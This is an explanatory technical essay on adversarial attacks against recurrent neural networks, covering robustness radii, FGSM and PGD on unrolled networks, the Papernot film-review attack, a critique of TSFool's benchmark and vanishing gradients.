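# Estimating the robustness of recurrent neural networks from the failure of attacks built for feedforward networks

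## Recurrent networks, adversarial inputs and the robustness radius

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence step by step, applying the same weights at each step and carrying a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Engineers use RNNs on speech, text and time series such as heartbeat recordings. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network's output wrong. RNNs are vulnerable to them, as other neural networks are. However, most methods for finding these perturbations were designed for feedforward networks, which compute an output in one pass through their layers and carry no state between inputs. These methods were usually tested on image classifiers, and they often do worse on RNNs.

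An attack is a search for adversarial inputs, and it can fail even when many exist. The failure of attacks built for feedforward networks therefore doesn't show that recurrent networks are harder to fool, though in some cases they may be.

### The networks

The simplest RNN updates its hidden state $h_t$ at every step $t$ by

$$h_t = \tanh(U x_t + W h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and the matrices $U$ and $W$ and the vector $b$ hold the weights that training has fixed. The function tanh squashes each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. A change to $x_1$ alters $h_1$, which alters $h_2$ through $W$, and so on down the sequence, so an early change reaches the final state only after many passes through the same matrix and the same squashing function. In an ordinary feedforward network the whole input enters at the bottom and each layer has weights of its own.

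The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and a set of gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current input and the previous hidden state, that multiplies another vector coordinate by coordinate. In the version that Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, analyse, the updates are

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

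The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result passes to the hidden state. When the forget gate is near 1, a coordinate of the cell state can persist almost unchanged over many steps. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) works similarly but has fewer gates and no separate cell state. Its update gate mixes the old hidden state with a new candidate, and its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into that candidate.

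The kind of output also matters. A classifier of film reviews reads every word and then gives one label, while a forecasting network may give an output at every step. A single label is either right or wrong, but when the output is a sequence of numbers, someone has to decide how far it must move before it counts as wrong. Ko and colleagues restrict their analysis to classifiers for this reason, and one label per sequence is the main case here too.

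### The perturbation and the radius

Write $f(x)$ for the label that a network gives to input $x$. The attacker's problem is then a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

That is the untargeted form, in which any other label counts as success. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label $t$, so the constraint becomes $f(x+\delta) = t$. For networks with an output at every step, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) replaces the constraint with $\|f(x+\delta) - y^*\| < \Delta$, so the output must be within a tolerance $\Delta$ of the attacker's desired sequence $y^*$.

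The robustness radius $r(x)$ is the untargeted minimum, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the network's decision at $x$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) calls it the minimum adversarial distortion. *Attack as Defense* (2021) fixes a threshold $\epsilon$ and calls a network locally robust at $x$ if no perturbation of size up to $\epsilon$ changes its decision, or equivalently, if $\epsilon < r(x)$.

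The radius is defined for a single input, so a network can have a large radius at one sentence and a tiny one at the next. It is also relative to the network's own decision, right or wrong. Some papers measure against the correct label instead, which makes the required change zero for every input the network already gets wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this covers a fifth of the inputs for a classifier with 80% accuracy. The untargeted radius is the smallest of the targeted ones, so a failed attempt to reach one particular label does not test the others.

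The radius also depends on the norm, and three norms are common. $L_0$ counts the coordinates that change, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single coordinate. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with values from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white has size 1 in all three norms. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a smaller change in $L_\infty$, where its size is 0.1, but a larger one in $L_2$ (2.8) and $L_0$ (784).

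### Measuring a change to a sequence

A perturbation of a sequence with $m$ steps is a list $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_m$, so a budget of $\epsilon$ can be defined in several ways. It may apply to every step, so that each $\|\delta_t\|_p \le \epsilon$ and the attacker can use the full budget at all $m$ steps. It may apply to a single step, with the others held fixed. Or it may limit the number of steps that change, but not the size of each change.

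Ko and colleagues apply the budget to each step, and note that a budget of $\epsilon$ per step in the $L_p$ norm comes to $m^{1/p}\epsilon$ over a sequence of $m$ steps. This factor is easy to overlook and can reverse a comparison. They attacked RNNs trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with each image cut into frames that the network reads in order. For two networks with 64 hidden units, the average perturbation that the attack found, measured in $L_2$ at the most heavily changed frame, was 1.71 with 4 frames and 0.93 with 14. The 14-frame network is therefore about half as robust per frame, but multiplying by $\sqrt{4}$ and $\sqrt{14}$ gives similar budgets over the whole image, 3.41 and 3.47. These are upper limits on the total perturbation, since the attack may not have used the full budget in every frame. In $L_\infty$, where the factor is 1, the figures are 0.30 and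 0.33, with the 14-frame network slightly ahead.

When only one step can be perturbed, each position has its own radius, and these radii can differ a good deal. When Ko and colleagues ran their method on digits recorded as pen strokes, points late in the drawing tended to tolerate larger changes than early ones. They explain this by noting that a point affects only the points after it.

Counting changed steps suits text, where the attacker swaps words, but it is a crude measure because it ignores how noticeable each swap is. Papernot and colleagues reversed their classifier's label for a review that began "I wouldn't rent this one" by replacing "I" with "Excellent", which changed only one step out of ten but would be obvious to any reader. Words are also discrete, so an attacker cannot move one by 0.01. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes how this led research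 on text away from small numerical changes and towards rewrites that keep the meaning. A radius measured in the space of word vectors may therefore not correspond to any sentence that someone could write.

The problem with attacking numerical series is that the changes are easy to see. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, changed a single value by about 38% in a photograph and in a heartbeat recording. The change is hard to see in the photograph but obvious in the recording.

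None of these measures records when the input is changed. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on a learned recurrent model of their surroundings, compared attacks on all frames, on the first half of an episode, on the second half and on every other frame. Attacks on all frames did the most damage, but attacks on every other frame still degraded performance substantially, which suggests that the hidden state does not fully recover during one clean frame. Attacks on the two halves of an episode also had different effects, though the count of changed steps would be the same for both.

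### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step of fixed size in the direction that raises the network's loss $L$:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

FGSM is based on the idea that networks behave almost linearly. If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $w$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves its output by $\epsilon w n$, which grows with $n$ while the $L_\infty$ size of the shift stays at $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues list LSTMs among the networks that people deliberately design to be nearly linear so that they are easier to train. By this reasoning, FGSM should also work against recurrent networks.

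Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step projects the result back into the set $S$ of inputs within the budget:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^k, y))\big)$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test. Both FGSM and PGD search for an adversarial input within a perturbation budget set in advance, and the result is whether they found one.

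The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation directly. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big)$$

where $Z_i$ is the network's raw score for label $i$ before it turns scores into probabilities. The second term reaches zero once the target label $t$ scores at least as high as every other, and a binary search picks a constant $c$ just large enough for that to happen. It costs far more computation than FGSM, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still presents it as the stronger of the two.

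The Jacobian saliency attack is an $L_0$ attack. It computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and uses it to pick the input features that most raise the target label's score while lowering the others. It changes those features and repeats the process until the network predicts the target label or a limit is reached. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, reported 97% success on handwritten digits with about 4% of the features changed. They designed the method for "any feedforward (acyclic) DNN", a deep neural network without loops.

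Decision-based attacks such as Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump query the network for its label instead of using gradients, and search along the boundary between labels for a point close to the original input. Wang and colleagues count these among the few query-based attacks that carry over to time series, but describe them as extremely slow.

### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

If any of these attacks finds a perturbation $\delta$ that changes the network's decision, then $r(x) \le \|\delta\|$, because the radius is the smallest norm of any such perturbation. This bound holds regardless of how the attack found $\delta$, and anyone can check it by running the network once on $x + \delta$.

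If the attack instead fails at budget $\epsilon$, the failure gives no bound on $r(x)$. Showing that $r(x) > \epsilon$ would require ruling out every perturbation in the budget, and the attack tried only a few. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation up to some size $\beta$ changes the decision, which gives $r(x) \ge \beta$. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that attacks give upper bounds, while a security guarantee needs a lower bound.

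He also gives a construction that shows how misleading it can be to infer robustness from a failed attack. In front of an ordinary, fragile image classifier, he inserts a staircase function that rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Images stored with 8 bits per pixel already consist of such multiples, so the new network gives the same answer as the original on every one of them, and the radius measured over those images is unchanged. But the staircase is flat between its jumps, so the gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image unchanged. This is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial perturbations exist but the network's gradients are useless for finding them.

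Defensive distillation misled people for a while about how robust networks were. The technique trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and it cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then ran their own attacks on distilled networks and succeeded on every image. Their tests also show how much an upper bound on the robustness radius can depend on details of the search. On the same network, the best and worst of seven loss functions differed by a factor of three in the quality of the perturbations they produced, and the worst was the one that earlier papers had recommended most often.

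A failed attack can still count as evidence if there is independent reason to think it would have found a perturbation if one existed. Mądry and colleagues tried to supply such a reason for PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, so they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. Their networks were feedforward image classifiers, and the conjecture would need separate evidence for a recurrent network that applies the same matrix dozens of times.

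When a certificate and a successful attack are both available, they give lower and upper bounds on the radius, respectively. For the 4-frame RNN above, Ko and colleagues certified an average of 0.25 per frame in $L_2$, compared with the 1.71 that the attack found. The average radius lies between these two values, which differ by a factor of nearly seven.

### Two ways to use a feedforward attack on a recurrent network

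An attacker's options depend on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what it may change and by how much. In 2015, Papernot and colleagues ranked attackers from those who have the training data and the full network down to those who have seen only some of the network's inputs and outputs. In practice, an attacker of a recurrent network chooses between two approaches.

Direct application means running the attack on the recurrent network itself, using its own gradients or outputs. To get gradients, the attacker first unrolls the network, writing out its steps as one long computation without loops. Transfer means crafting the perturbation on one network, the surrogate, and trying it on another, the target. This can work because networks with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues discuss. A transferred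 perturbation that succeeds gives an upper bound on the target's radius, just as a directly crafted one does. A failed transfer is weaker evidence of robustness than a failed direct attack, because the search didn't use the target's gradients or outputs.

Both routes fail on recurrent networks, and the literature does not agree on why. Wang and colleagues write that attacks built for feedforward networks cannot perform well on recurrent classifiers of time series, because the network's loop prevents direct differentiation. That overstates the obstacle, since Papernot and colleagues had differentiated an LSTM by unrolling it in 2016. Wang and colleagues know of that work, and their fuller objection is that unrolling is slow and scales badly to long series. That may well be true, but it is a limitation of the attacks and would hold even if the networks were fragile. Each failure, direct or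 transferred, could therefore mean either that $r(x)$ is larger than the budget or that the attack missed an adversarial perturbation within the budget.

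## Running a feedforward attack on an unrolled recurrent network

Gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD need the derivative of a network's output with respect to its input. In a feedforward network, the attacker computes it with the chain rule, working back layer by layer from the output. The attacker can't apply the chain rule directly to a recurrent network's loop, so they unroll the network first. Researchers had used unrolling to train recurrent networks since the late 1980s, and Papernot and colleagues later applied it to adversarial inputs.

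### The derivative of an unrolled network

For a sequence of three inputs, substituting each hidden state into the next gives

$$h_3 = \tanh\big(U x_3 + W \tanh(U x_2 + W \tanh(U x_1 + W h_0 + b) + b) + b\big)$$

The right-hand side has no loop, so it is a three-layer feedforward network, except that the layers share their weights and a new part of the input enters at each one. Sharing weights complicates training a little, because training has to add up each weight's effects across all the steps. An attack avoids this complication because it changes only the inputs, and each input enters at only one step.

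Suppose that the network produces an output $y_j = V h_j + c$ at every step $j$, and that the attacker changes $x_i$ by a tiny amount $dx_i$. The hidden state at step $i$ then moves by $dh_i = D_i U\,dx_i$, where $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix containing the slope of tanh for each hidden unit, which is 1 minus the square of that unit's value. At each later step the change passes through the recurrent weights, so $dh_t = D_t W\,dh_{t-1}$. Chaining these together from step $i$ to step $j$ gives

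$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = V\,(D_j W)(D_{j-1} W)\cdots(D_{i+1} W)\,D_i U \qquad (i \le j)$$

When $i = j$, the factors containing $W$ drop out. When $i > j$, the derivative is zero, since a later input cannot affect an earlier output. The Jacobian of the whole network consists of these blocks for every pair of steps.

A network with a single hidden unit illustrates the formula. Let $U = V = 1$, $W = 0.8$, all biases be zero, and the inputs be 0.5, 0 and 0. The hidden states are then 0.46, 0.35 and 0.28, and the slopes are 0.79, 0.87 and 0.92. The derivative of the last output is 0.92 with respect to the last input and 0.92 × 0.8 × 0.87 = 0.65 with respect to the second. For the first input, multiplying again by 0.8 and by the slope 0.79 gives 0.41. Over a long sequence this product can shrink almost to zero, and the gradient is then correct but of little use to an attacker.

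The same derivation works for an LSTM if the hidden state and cell state are treated as one vector. For a fixed sequence, the resulting gradient is as exact as an image classifier's. However, it describes only the effect of small changes to values at existing steps. It doesn't cover inserting or deleting a step, because that would change the unrolled network itself.

FGSM doesn't need the full Jacobian because it uses only the gradient of a scalar loss. Papernot and colleagues note that the method applies to any recurrent network with a differentiable loss and continuous inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues had already run it on a Boltzmann machine with recurrent connections. For their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues chose text, which is not continuous.

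### Changing the label of a film review

The attack's target was an LSTM network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It converts each word into an embedding, a vector of 128 coordinates, and passes the embeddings through an LSTM layer. It then averages that layer's outputs over the review and turns the average into two probabilities. The dictionary has 10,000 common words and one entry that stands for every other word. After training on slightly more than 2,000 reviews, the network labelled all of them correctly, but only 78.21% of 500 test reviews.

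The attack differentiates the network's raw score for its current label with respect to each word's embedding. This gives a vector $J_i$ for word $i$, and the signs of its entries show which way to move each of the embedding's 128 coordinates. The feedforward version uses a saliency map to balance the target label against all the others. With only two labels, the map is unnecessary because lowering one probability raises the other.

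An attacker on images would now move the input a little against the gradient. Here the attacker has to submit real words, so the algorithm picks a word $i$ in the review and replaces it with the dictionary word

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z \in D} \big\| \,\mathrm{sign}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sign}(J_i)\, \big\|$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the word now in that position and $D$ is the dictionary. In other words, it looks for the word whose direction from the old one agrees with the desired direction on as many coordinates as possible. It repeats this with other words until the label changes.

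The algorithm reversed the label of all 2,000 training reviews. Papernot and colleagues report that it changed an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words.

That average is an upper bound on the number of words an attacker would have to change, and probably a loose one. The published algorithm has no rule for deciding which word to replace next, although it could have used the gradient to choose. It also keeps using the gradient of the original review after some of the words have changed. This crude search still succeeded every time, which suggests that the network was fragile, at least when the size of an attack is measured by the number of words changed.

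However, there are no results for the test reviews. There is also no comparison with random substitutions, so it is hard to tell how much the gradient helped. The averaging layer also made the attack easier. Every hidden state feeds directly into the average, so even the first word of a review has a short path to the output, and its gradient does not have to pass through 70 further steps, where it could vanish. A classifier that reads only the last hidden state would be a harder test.

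### Gradients and discrete inputs

A gradient describes how the network responds to small changes around the current point, but in an embedding space there may be no other word nearby. Replacing one word with another often requires a long jump, and the gradient at the starting point may not predict how the network's response changes over that distance.

A replacement word is also unlikely to move the embedding in exactly the desired direction, because 128 coordinates allow $2^{128}$ patterns of signs and the dictionary has only 10,000 words. If the signs were independent coin flips, a typical word would match the desired pattern on 64 coordinates and the best word on about 85, so even the best replacement would move a third of the coordinates the wrong way. But embeddings from a trained network are not random. Training a sentiment classifier should push positive and negative words apart,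 which may be why the algorithm tended to choose words of strong praise.

Matching signs also ignores magnitudes. To first order, swapping $x_i$ for $z$ changes the score by $J_i \cdot (z - x_i)$, which depends on how steeply the score changes along each coordinate and how far $z$ is from $x_i$ along it. A word could therefore match signs on 100 coordinates that barely affect the score but not on the few that affect it most.

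The algorithm does not check grammar or meaning. Papernot and colleagues left it to future work to make the altered reviews grammatical and the changes hard for a reader to notice.

These obstacles make text harder to attack with gradients than images, but they have little to do with recurrence. An attacker would have to choose words from the same dictionary if the target were a feedforward network that reads word embeddings. So when a gradient attack fails on a recurrent text classifier, the cause may be the discrete input. A fair comparison with feedforward networks would have to use the same kind of input for both.

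### Steering an output sequence

For their second experiment, Papernot and colleagues used a simple RNN that takes ten steps of five numbers and produces ten steps of three numbers. They trained it on 100 synthetic pairs of sequences in which each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier.

To change the output at step $j$ without disturbing the rest, the attacker looks for input values with a large derivative for step $j$ and small derivatives for every other step. Each chosen value then moves in the direction

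$$\mathrm{sign}\big(J[i,j]\big) \times \mathrm{sign}\big(y^*_j\big)$$

where $y^*_j$ is the output the attacker wants. (The rule would push the wrong way if the output already had the right sign but was too large. The sign of $y^*_j - y_j$ would be safer.)

In the example shown, the goal was to change one output value at step 5 and another at step 8. The attack did this by making large changes to one input value at step 4 and one at step 6. These lags of one and two steps match the way the data were built, so the Jacobian had recovered the real dependencies. This example is the only evidence, and no error figures or success rate are given. It does show that an attacker can use individual entries of a recurrent network's Jacobian, which would be impossible if the network could not be differentiated.

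### Does the loop prevent differentiation?

Wang and colleagues nevertheless cite Papernot and colleagues for the claim that the loop "prevents direct model differentiation". Papernot and colleagues do describe cycles as a potential obstacle in their introduction, but they remove the obstacle in their method section. The claim still appears in the version that Wang and colleagues published at a conference in 2024.

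Training an RNN by gradient descent already involves differentiating through the unrolled network. The same backward pass that computes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights can also compute the derivative with respect to the inputs, which an attack requires.

The remaining objection is that the attack needs too much memory and time. To run the backward pass, the computer has to store the intermediate values from every step. An LSTM with 100 hidden units produces about 600 numbers per step, or roughly a third of a megabyte for a series of 150 steps. A network of this size that read a minute of raw audio one sample at a time, at 16,000 samples per second, would need over two gigabytes, and PGD would repeat the whole calculation at each iteration. The objection is therefore partly right for very long sequences. But the time for a backward pass grows in proportion to the length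 of the sequence, as does the time for simply running the network. An attack that avoids gradients and queries the network thousands of times has to process the whole sequence on every query.

The experiments of Wang and colleagues do not test the objection, because their series are short. According to their released code, the series in the ten main datasets have 24 to 150 steps, and they set the limit of 150 to keep the experiments manageable. On these series FGSM, which needs one complete gradient per input, was the fastest attack, averaging 1.8 milliseconds per series compared with 23 for their own method.

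The one real obstacle to differentiating an RNN is in the software. Nvidia's cuDNN library, which runs recurrent layers on graphics processors, cannot compute the backward pass when the network is in evaluation mode. A user on the forum of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, hit this error while writing an adversarial attack, in a thread titled *RuntimeError*. In *When should we set torch.backends.cudnn.enabled to false, especially for LSTM?*, another user describes avoiding it by moving the network to the CPU, which was slow, or by switching cuDNN off. Putting the network in training mode removed the error but gave wrong results, probably because training mode can switch on random components such as dropout. An attacker who used training mode anyway would get a bad gradient and might well mistake the network for a robust one.

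### How TSFool works

Wang and colleagues' attack, TSFool, starts from time series that the classifier already gets wrong and searches for those that seem as if they should have been easy to classify. It does not use the network's gradients.

To find them, it builds a simplified copy of the RNN, a weighted finite automaton. The automaton has a limited set of states, each grouping similar outputs of the RNN, and it divides the range of input values into small intervals. For each interval, it stores a matrix of probabilities for moving from one state to another, estimated by running the RNN on the test set and counting the transitions. Multiplying the matrices for the successive values of a series gives the automaton's prediction. Because the automaton groups inputs by their raw values, Wang and colleagues expect its measure of similarity to be closer to human judgment.

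When the automaton labels a series correctly and the RNN does not, TSFool uses that series as a guide. Its target is the nearest series of the same class that the RNN labels correctly. Since the RNN gives the two series different labels, its decision boundary must cross the straight line between them. TSFool samples points along the line to narrow down where the label changes, then moves the target up to that point. Finally, it adds a little noise with some of the steps masked out at random, which produces a batch of slightly different adversarial series.

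For any classifier, recurrent or not, the robustness radius at $x$ is no larger than the distance from $x$ to the nearest point with a different predicted label. The distance to any misclassified neighbour is therefore an upper bound, even before an attack is run. TSFool tightens that bound along one line. It also aims for a point that still looks typical of the original class, so it does not always take the shortest path to the boundary.

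### The comparison with nine other attacks

Wang and colleagues trained LSTM classifiers on ten datasets with one value per step and one dataset with two. They compared TSFool with six white-box attacks, which use the network's internals, and three black-box attacks, which do not. DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, as estimated from the gradient, and Auto-Attack combines several attacks. The transfer attack used a public set of perturbed series that *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2019) crafted on a feedforward network.

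Each average below covers the ten single-valued datasets, leaving out the highest and lowest results. The last column gives the size of the perturbation as a share of the data's range.

| Attack | Success rate | Seconds per series | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.12% | 0.0018 | 37.13% |
| Jacobian saliency | 83.53% | 1.03 | 15.06% |
| DeepFool | 81.58% | 0.028 | 21.45% |
| PGD | 76.84% | 0.13 | 22.71% |
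| Carlini-Wagner | 69.90% | 3.20 | 5.16% |
| Auto-Attack | 80.11% | 0.18 | 22.55% |
| Boundary Attack | 79.01% | 9.04 | 3.04% |
| HopSkipJump | 83.17% | 12.31 | 3.86% |
| Transfer | 19.54% | not reported | 7.68% |
| TSFool | 87.76% | 0.023 | 4.63% |

On the eleventh dataset TSFool scored 100%, the Jacobian saliency attack and HopSkipJump 86.67%, and Carlini-Wagner 40%.

These results are odd for a paper whose premise is that existing attacks do poorly on recurrent networks. The Jacobian saliency attack, designed for feedforward networks, came within about four points of TSFool, and only the transferred perturbations clearly failed.

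The white-box attacks almost certainly had the LSTM's true gradients. Wang and colleagues' released code passes the trained LSTM itself to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks. The library's white-box interface computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and a second interface provides the gradients of individual class scores. PyTorch computes such gradients by working back through every step of the sequence, which is what unrolling means in practice.

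These attacks were only lightly tuned, and all of them ran with the library's default settings. Wang and colleagues tried five values for each of the main settings on one dataset of heartbeat recordings, ECG200, and judged the default to be best or close to it in 13 of 16 cases. The three exceptions were the perturbation budgets of FGSM, PGD and Auto-Attack, which largely determine the figures in the last column. The default budget of 0.3 per value is 8% of the range in a set of simulated curves and 72% in a set of finger-bone outlines. FGSM always uses the whole budget, so its average of 37% reflects the default setting and gives almost no indication of how small a perturbation would have been enough. Carlini-Wagner ran for only ten iterations, in its $L_\infty$ form. The version of Auto-Attack in the code combined three gradient-based methods and had no query-based method to use if the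 gradients were useless.

The success rates are harder to interpret, because the paper does not define them. On each of the six two-class datasets, at least one of the existing attacks has a success rate equal to the classifier's accuracy on unperturbed data. On ECG200 the classifier is 74% accurate, and DeepFool, Auto-Attack and HopSkipJump all score 74.00%. The rate probably measures how often the classifier is wrong about the true label after the attack. With two classes, changing a wrong decision makes it right, so an attack that changed the decision on all 100 test series would score 74%. The transfer results also fit this reading, since the transferred perturbations score 27% on ECG200, where the classifier gets 26% wrong without any attack.

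If that is right, HopSkipJump and the Jacobian saliency attack each changed every decision on four of the six two-class datasets. TSFool chooses targets that the classifier gets right, so changing every decision would give it 100%, and much of its lead could come from how the score is calculated. But when Wang and colleagues ran the other attacks only on TSFool's chosen targets, where they too should have been able to reach 100%, most scored between 79% and 84%, and Boundary Attack scored 39%. This result does not fit that explanation, and the published figures are not enough to explain why.

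TSFool's success rates are based on attacks on only a few test series. By default it makes 20 perturbed copies of each target, so its 80 adversarial series on the GunPoint dataset correspond to four targets, and the 20 behind its perfect score on the eleventh dataset correspond to one. Wang and colleagues also tested an extended version that attacks every test series, as the other methods do. Its success rate was 83.93%, about the same as the Jacobian saliency attack and HopSkipJump, and its average perturbation was 10.71%, compared with 4.63% for the standard version.

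The benchmark provides no evidence that these LSTMs are robust. Where the existing attacks look bad, it is mostly because their default settings produce large perturbations. On another set of bone outlines with two classes, the Jacobian saliency attack reached the score that corresponds to changing every decision with an average perturbation of 1.08% of the range, while TSFool needed 2.40%.

PGD did worse on the same dataset. It could move every value by up to 0.3, about 64% of the range, but its score means it failed on at least 53 of the 229 series the classifier had labelled correctly. HopSkipJump apparently changed the decision on all of them, with perturbations that averaged 1.61% of the range. PGD's search therefore almost certainly missed adversarial examples that existed, perhaps because its default step of 0.1, a fifth of the range, was too large for such small margins.

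## Vanishing and saturated gradients

The film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked averages its LSTM's outputs, but many recurrent classifiers use only the last hidden state. In these, an early input can affect the label only through every later step, and its gradient must pass back through the same steps. Gong and Poellabauer (2018) argue in *Crafting Adversarial Examples For Speech Paralinguistics Applications* that this makes gradient attacks fail on long recordings.

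Gong and Poellabauer attacked WaveRNN, which takes raw audio and predicts an attribute of the speaker, such as gender or emotion. It splits a six-second recording of 96,000 samples into 150 frames of 40 milliseconds and processes each frame with convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the signal. An LSTM with 64 units then processes the outputs in order. Gong and Poellabauer plotted the derivative of the trained network's loss with respect to each sample, and it was close to zero for the first 60,000 samples.

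### The derivation

They explain this with a simple RNN, $s_t = \tanh(U x_t + W s_{t-1})$, whose prediction $\hat y$ depends only on the final state $s_n$. For a loss $J$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \hat y}\,\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial s_n}\left(\prod_{j=i}^{n-1}\frac{\partial s_{j+1}}{\partial s_j}\right)\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_i}$$

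Because the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, Gong and Poellabauer conclude that each factor in the product has a norm of at most 1. They argue that the product, and therefore the gradient, tends to zero as the gap between $i$ and $n$ grows.

This bound leaves out the recurrent weights. Each factor in the derivative of the unrolled network is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes multiplied by $W$, and its norm can exceed 1 if the entries of $W$ are large enough. For example, if a single hidden unit has a recurrent weight of 1.2, a state of 0 and no input, the slope of tanh is 1, so each factor is 1.2 and the product over 50 steps is about 9,100.

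The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the bound were right. The numbers 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on are all below 1, but their product tends to 1/2. To guarantee that the product vanishes, the factors have to stay below 1 by some fixed margin.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, had included both the weights and the margin. If every factor has a norm of at most $\eta < 1$, the product shrinks at least as fast as $\eta^{n-i}$. For a tanh network, it is enough that the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which $W$ can stretch any vector, is below 1. *On Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks Quantization* (2024) gives the condition in this form. Pascanu and colleagues state it for the largest eigenvalue, although their proof bounds norms, and the eigenvalue version can fail. For example, both eigenvalues of

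$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ 4 & -4 \end{pmatrix}$$

are zero. But if the two units have slopes of 1 and 0.5, the factor $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)\,W$ has an eigenvalue of 2, and a gradient can double at every step.

The derivation therefore shows only that gradients can vanish. It also describes a plain RNN, whereas WaveRNN uses an LSTM. In an LSTM, the direct path from one cell state to the next multiplies the gradient by the forget gate $f_t$, which can stay close to 1. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that gates counteract the shrinkage caused by the recurrent matrix but not by the flat parts of tanh.

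The gradient can still fade in a network with gates. Sample 60,000 is in frame 94, 56 steps before the end. If the forget gates averaged 0.9, the direct path would multiply that sample's gradient by about 0.003 and the first frame's by about 0.00000015. Both would look like zero on an ordinary plot. Gong and Poellabauer similarly suggest that the LSTM still forgets some of its input.

### Tiny gradients and the sign

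FGSM adds $\epsilon$ times the sign of the gradient, so a derivative of $10^{-12}$ moves a sample as far as a derivative of 1. The usual form of PGD also uses the sign. A small gradient harms these attacks only if it rounds to zero or has a misleading sign. Gong and Poellabauer write that an FGSM perturbation of WaveRNN would have meaningful values only at the end of the recording, but this would be true only if the derivatives for earlier samples rounded to zero or had misleading signs.

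A gradient has to shrink a lot before it rounds to zero. Networks usually compute in single precision, where the smallest positive number is $2^{-149}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. WaveRNN's first and last frames are 149 steps apart, so a gradient that started at 1 and halved at every step would just reach this limit. If it were multiplied by 0.8 at each step, it would end at about $4 \times 10^{-15}$, which single precision can represent easily.

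The gradient's sign can be wrong when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel and the rounding error exceeds their sum. It can also be right for very small changes but wrong for a change of size $\epsilon$, because the network is nonlinear over that range.

An attack that moves each sample in proportion to its derivative is more vulnerable to vanishing gradients. It would barely change the early samples, even if changing them would help. Gong and Poellabauer's plot is a reason to expect trouble for this kind of attack, but they used FGSM, and they inferred its failure on WaveRNN from the gradients without reporting an FGSM attack on that model.

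### A network that forgets

A small gradient may simply mean that the input has little effect. Consider a linear recurrent network with one unit,

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + x_t$$

that reads 50 steps and labels the sequence by whether $s_{50}$ is above a threshold. Suppose that $s_{50}$ is above the threshold by 1, so the attacker has to lower it by 1. A change at step $i$ reaches the final state multiplied by $0.9^{50-i}$, which is also the derivative of $s_{50}$ with respect to $x_i$.

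| Steps the attacker may change | Change needed at each |
|---|---|
| First step only | about 175 |
| Last step only | 1 |
| Last 20 steps | 0.114 |
| All 50 steps | 0.1005 |

The decision flips once the change slightly exceeds these values. The derivative at the first step is only 0.0057, but no attack could do better there, because the network's output really does barely depend on that input. The robustness radius under a per-step budget is 0.1005, the reciprocal of the sum of all 50 derivatives. Because the network is linear, FGSM finds this radius exactly.

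An attacker who lost the gradients of the first 30 steps would need a perturbation budget only 13% larger. If WaveRNN forgets in this way, the missing gradients for its first 60,000 samples would matter just as little. The attacker could put the perturbation in the other 36,000 samples, which are more than two seconds of audio.

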